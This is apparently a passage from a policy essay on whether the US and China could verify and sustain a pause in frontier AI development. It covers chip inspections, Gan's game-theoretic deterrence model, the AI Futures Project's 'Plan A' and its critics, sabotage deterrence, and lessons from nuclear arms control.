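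1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup> ≈ 96%

Neither government would have to trust a processor supplied by the other, because each could watch what the device sends. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The device would not find undeclared data centres, and it would work only if inspectors could make sure the building had no other connections.

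Export controls may provide the first large trial of such checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing them on chips that American companies sell abroad. In one check, an auditor directs a live video tour of a data centre to confirm that the chips are there. Testing would give engineers practice and help Washington enforce its rules. But Beijing may not accept a system as neutral if Washington first built it to enforce controls that China opposes.

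### A demonstration for sceptics

A government may doubt that inspectors would catch cheating, or it may fear that they would learn its secrets. Testing detection in a laboratory does not show whether inspections would expose secrets. The two governments could test detection and secrecy together in a working data centre with several thousand chips, including Chinese ones.

In a test, one team would try to run banned training without the inspectors noticing. Another would receive everything the inspectors and their instruments recorded and try to learn from it about the models and any other work in the building. Each government should choose the team that attacks the other's interests, because neither would believe a test passed by people friendly to its rival.

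The governments should agree on the pass marks beforehand. In the example above, a banned run takes 58 days, so inspectors who noticed it within two weeks would leave about six weeks to respond. The governments might require inspectors to catch 19 out of 20 attempts that quickly, with no more than one false accusation a year. The pass mark for secrecy should be that the second team learns nothing important that it could not have found out without the inspections.

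A separate exercise could test whether inspectors can find undeclared chips. Each government could secretly move a known number of chips out of declared sites and see how many the other side's inspectors found. If inspectors did badly at this but well inside the data centre, the two governments could still agree on a limit loose enough that the chips they missed would not matter. If inspectors did badly at both, a sceptical government would be right to refuse a limit.

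Good results might persuade an official who fears theft or cheating, but they would not persuade one who rejects any outside authority over his country's AI, or one who expects to win the race and sees no reason to stop.

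## What would bring AI rivals into a pause and keep them there

Rival governments would each need a reason to stop developing frontier AI and a reason not to start again in secret. Good inspections could show each government whether its rival had stopped, but they would not supply either reason. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to work out how long both reasons could last.

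In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. During a pause, both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Each government can pause or secretly carry on, and the table shows what it gets in each case.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without monitoring the two governments race and get 1.0 each instead of the 2.5 they would get from a joint pause.

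Gan builds these payoffs from simpler guesses. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over what follows is worth another 4, which the two would split evenly unless one broke out and the other never responded. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

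### What deterrence costs

If a government learns of a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries get the 1.0 of a contested race. Let P be the chance of catching a breakout in time. A government will keep to the pause if

2.5 ≥ P × 1.0 + (1 − P) × 3.2

This requires P to be at least 0.32. Inspectors can miss two breakouts out of three and still make cheating a bad bet.

"In time" means before the follower catches up with the paused leader. At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months, twice the follower's six-month lag, because the follower slows down as the gap closes. About four-fifths of its progress comes from methods that spread from the leader, and as there is less left to copy, it must rely on its own slower research.

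Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, it would uncover a secret programme. To have a 0.32 chance of uncovering one within 12 months, the two sides need a rate of about 0.032 a month, since 1 − e<sup>−0.032 × 12</sup> ≈ 0.32. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each side than a race, and monitoring reduces that value by 27 times the monthly rate, so each side would accept a rate of up to 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056, which is more than they need.

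Deterrence in this sense gives little protection against a government that cheats anyway, because its breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would require about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either side would pay for.

### Why the pause runs out of time

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. The follower stays exactly as far behind in capability, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute and needs less time to catch up.

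| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Most either side would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The two sides can sustain the pause until month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. After that they could still deter a breakout, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh what they gain from the pause. An official who tracked only the two countries' best models would not notice this shift, because those models would not change.

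The date moves a good deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

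Matched safety research makes the joint pause safer. In Gan's example, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Each side is then less tempted to break out and will pay more for monitoring. The example stops at month 31.8 because Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and a breakout after month 31.8 would not succeed before the planned restart.

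### How far to trust these dates

Nobody has measured what survival or control is worth to a government, and Gan calls the payoffs illustrative, but the length of the pause depends heavily on them. If control were worth 10 instead of 4, the pause would end at about month 12 under the same formulas. Leaders who think AI will decide who dominates the century would be harder to hold to a pause than leaders who see it as an ordinary industry.

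The model also leaves out the transparency–security trade-off, because Gan treats monitoring only as an expense. Suppose inspections exposed secrets worth 0.5 to each side, whether or not anyone cheated. The most either side would pay for monitoring would drop from 0.056 to 0.037, and the pause would end before month 6. If the secrets were worth more than about 0.64, neither side would begin the pause.

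Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, even after both sides have signed an agreement and paid for the monitoring, because a government that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. The model can therefore show that a pause is possible, but it gives no reason to think that rivals would reach one.

In Gan's simulation, a leader that ignored a follower's breakout and restarted on schedule after three years would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower therefore has little reason to break out unless a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack. Gan assumes that the follower wins something decisive by passing a paused leader.

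Governments that take the danger seriously may also find a pause harder to enforce. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who believes superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be militarily decisive should also see that racing towards it risks war between great powers and loss of control. Those risks ought to make a pause attractive, but the pause in Gan's model depends on a threat to resume racing. A government that thinks a race would probably end in disaster may prefer to let a rival cheat than to carry out that threat. When Gan puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80%, the leader's threat is not believable until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race more survivable. The pause then holds only until month 10.4.

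### A five-year pause

The most detailed proposal for a pause is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The scenario's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group wants governments to bring this scenario about, unlike its earlier *AI 2027*, which described an AI race that ends in disaster. *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

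The two countries make their deal in 2029. They keep developing AI under supervision until 2035, when it matches the best human experts, and then pause for five years. Each side declares its compute, and developers may train models only in data centres that inspectors audit. Developers also publish their research so that a dangerous method cannot stay secret.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says he thinks China might agree to it because China also fears losing control of AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and use sales records to trace existing ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

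A government could hide the other 1.5% of its chips and train a military system on them, but the group calculates that this would take more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage. Gan's dates are therefore not a forecast for Plan A. In Gan's example, a cheating government secretly uses its whole programme, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. At that rate, a government cheating with 1.5% of its chips would do its own research at about 12% of the normal speed. Gan's pause also begins much earlier, when AI can first automate machine learning engineering.

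Alexander gives three reasons why the pause should not last much longer. Arms agreements tend to collapse, as New START and the Iran deal did. A hidden programme would make some progress each year. Chips and training methods also improve, so eventually somebody could train a dangerous model on a few computers that no inspector would find.

If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's newer compute. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China in Canada, where each could disable the other's without attacking the other's homeland. Each side could also hold a kill switch for the other's chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes American chips that would stop unless China kept sending them encrypted messages.

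The critic behind that phrase, Tom Davidson, worries that chips would accumulate during a pause, much as Gan assumes, and that a government that broke the deal could suddenly use them all to train stronger models. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that such a government could also apply every method that the two sides had published and then banned. Davidson thinks this matters little to someone who is almost certain that racing means extinction. But it could matter more to someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects compute shortages to slow AI down anyway, because the pause could make a sudden leap possible.

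One remedy is to restrict the chips themselves. In a discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, a contributor from Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, preferred tight limits on the supply of compute and thought these could provide 15 to 30 more years in many cases. Such limits would also help in Gan's model, where the response window shrinks only while compute grows. But they would have to cover chips for ordinary business as well, which would make the pause far more expensive.

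### Who would agree to Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A contains no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout at each other until Xi Jinping gives in. Governments would hesitate to give a rival a kill switch for their data centres if a shouting match between presidents were the only way to resolve a disagreement before the rival used it.

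The kill switch also lacks a clear trigger. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts often disagree about whether an advance in AI is dangerous. A country whose economy relied less on AI might shut down everyone's chips to gain an advantage.

One author replied that the plan would still be better than no agreement, and invited critics to propose better rules. That is a fair comparison with an uncontrolled race, but it does not help an official in Beijing or Washington decide whether to sign. A pause needs rules for ordinary disputes, because most disputes will not justify destroying a data centre.

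According to the same critique, China may not expect to lose. It makes more electricity, batteries and industrial robots than the United States, and it trails in AI by perhaps eight months. The author accepted that if China caught up, or did not think a gap of a few months mattered, the argument that it would agree to a pause would be much weaker. The United States might then have more reason to want a deal.

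Combined with Gan's results, this leaves a fairly narrow range of conditions in which a pause could work. A leader that is far ahead has plenty of time to respond to a breakout but sees little need for a deal. When the rivals are close, both may want a deal, but neither would have long to respond to cheating. If they were equal in capability and compute, and a secret lead equal to six months of full-speed progress was enough to win, the governments Gan considers would not pay for enough monitoring to support a pause.

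*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, collects several objections to the plan. The journalist Timothy B. Lee does not believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, so he sees little reason to pause. Kyle Corbitt thinks the politics are naive and cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks Plan A is too permissive. He expects people who use AI to solve AI safety to settle on wrong answers, and would rather shut development down.

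MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans dangerous research. People could keep using today's safer systems.

### Fear of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rivals might restrain each other without any pause agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state would sabotage its rival's project if it saw the rival getting close to AI powerful enough to dominate everyone. It might corrupt the training run, attack the data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the building. Because each side can expect this response, they argued, the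 threat should deter both from trying to build such AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states may hold back from seeking AI dominance because rivals could sabotage their projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. In the paper's view, the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments tell each other which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of these sites to avoid false alarms.

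*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* defends deterrence on the grounds that a state that controlled a superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly on power". That state would probably have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents first. A government that believed a rival might gain such a monopoly would have a strong reason to strike early.

Critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have questioned the theory. Longterm Wiki lists their concerns as poor visibility into rival projects, unclear red lines, the risk of escalation and the weakness of the nuclear comparison. These problems make each other worse. A state that cannot see its rival's progress must guess when to act, and if it has never said what would trigger sabotage, the rival may mistake sabotage for the start of a war.

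Nuclear history provides some evidence about how well sabotage works, though it applies to AI only by analogy. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 damaged its enrichment sites, but inspectors then lost track of its most dangerous material. An attack on a data centre might similarly destroy the chips while copies of the model survived elsewhere, and the victim would probably hide its next project better.

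The threat of sabotage can also help enforce a pause. A government too frightened of a race to restart its own programme could instead threaten to sabotage the programme of a state that cheats. The table adds this threat to Gan's model, using invented numbers in which sabotage reduces a caught cheat's payoff from 1.0 to 0.5.

| Case | Shortest workable window (months) | Last month the pause holds |
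|---|---|---|
| Gan's example, without sabotage | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Sabotage only after a detected breakout | 5.4 | About 26 |
| The same, but each side also sees a one-in-five chance of sabotage when nobody has caught it cheating | 7.4 | About 17 |

Threatening sabotage only against a side that cheats helps about as much as matched safety research. But if each side thinks it might be sabotaged even if it complies, the pause ends sooner than it would without the threat. This is a form of Pauly's assurance dilemma, because the malware and spies that make the threat believable also make a promise of restraint hard to believe.

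### Assurances for a pause

No AI agreement yet exists that could test these assurances, so the lessons drawn below from nuclear history are inferences. The assurances would not all reassure the same government.

| Assurance | The fear it would answer | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A preserved lead | Washington's, of losing its advantage by stopping | Gan |
| Relief from chip controls | Beijing's, of being held back for good | Baker and colleagues, as a use for verification |
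| Shared benefits | That others will keep the gains | AI Futures Project |
| A pledge against sabotage | Both sides', of attack while they comply | Neither government |
| Third-country inspectors | Both sides', of spies | Baker and colleagues, with reservations |
| A scheduled restart | That the pause will become permanent | AI Futures Project and Gan |

In Gan's model, the leader keeps its capability lead throughout the pause. The more it could win with that lead, the less the follower gains from pausing. If the leader expects to get 55% of control in a race instead of half, the agreement ends at month 10.8. At 60%, it ends at month 2.9. Washington may therefore want a lead so secure that Beijing has little reason to stay in a pause that preserves it.

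A lead would be more believable if the leader's methods did not leak. Halving the rate at which they spread lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. American companies could improve their security without anyone's permission. Plan A instead requires developers to publish their research, which makes advances harder to hide but would also help a follower catch up.

Easing chip controls conflicts more directly with preserving a lead. Baker and colleagues suggest that if Washington could verify how customers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Beijing would get compute for hospitals and businesses, and American firms would get revenue from the sales. But a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Both sides could then support a pause only if monitoring were much cheaper, or if the new chips went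 to audited data centres where it would be hard to start a secret training run.

Beijing would also have to believe that the relief would last. Washington's return to sanctions on Iran suggests that an export licence would be a weak assurance. Chips already delivered to China would be a stronger one, because a later president could stop further sales but could not easily take back the delivered chips. The two governments could therefore agree on one shipment of chips for each completed round of inspections. If the chips had an American kill switch, China would still have to trust Washington not to use it.

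Shared benefits are meant mainly for countries other than the two leaders. Under Plan A, those that follow the rules would get access to advanced AI, data centres on their territory and part of the wealth that AI creates. Kratsios's objection to global governance might not apply, since *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator above them. North Korea's experience suggests that the order of delivery matters, since it never received the power reactors it had been promised. A share of future wealth would be just as distant, whereas a government can use a working model or a data centre straight away.

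A pledge against sabotage would be a coercive assurance, but the September agreement between Washington and Beijing did not include such a pledge. India and Pakistan set a precedent in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites every January. The United States and China could do the same for declared data centres, with an exception for breaches established by a method both had agreed in advance.

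Such a pledge would be hard to check because sabotage can be covert. A corrupted training run may look like a programming error, and the victim may blame a foreign government for its own mistake. Joint investigations of serious failures would help, and governments could request them through the new incident channel. China also has reason to judge American promises by American conduct. Cebul and colleagues cite research finding that Mao dismissed American promises of restraint after American forces crossed into North Korea in 1950. If Washington kept breaking into Chinese AI companies during a pause, Beijing would probably dismiss its pledge too.

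Using inspectors from third countries to ease the fear of spies can fail, as it did after the Korean armistice of 1953. One side chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the other chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, to check that neither side brought in new weapons. Each side soon accused the other's choices of bias, and the inspections at ports and airfields ended in 1956. AI inspectors would be more credible if both governments had approved every one of them and they took no data home. Plan A instead uses third countries as hosts for data centres that the rival can reach.

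A scheduled restart may be the easiest of these promises to believe, because each government already wants to resume development. It would also address the kind of objection India raised to the NPT, that its unequal terms had become permanent. MIRI's plan is weaker on this point because it would hold development back until AI can advance without grave risks, and a government that was behind could suspect that its rival would never agree that the time had come.

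The restart date can also reduce the need for monitoring during the pause. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up, so it could not overtake the leader during an 11-month pause even if nobody noticed. The two governments could then inspect each other thoroughly and, if they found nothing, renew for 8 months and later for 6, for a total of 25 months. Each term would be shorter because the follower would need less time to catch up. Inspectors would have to be thorough only at the renewals, though a cheat they missed could overtake the leader during the next term. Two equally advanced countries could not rely on this, because a secret programme would put one of them ahead from its first day.
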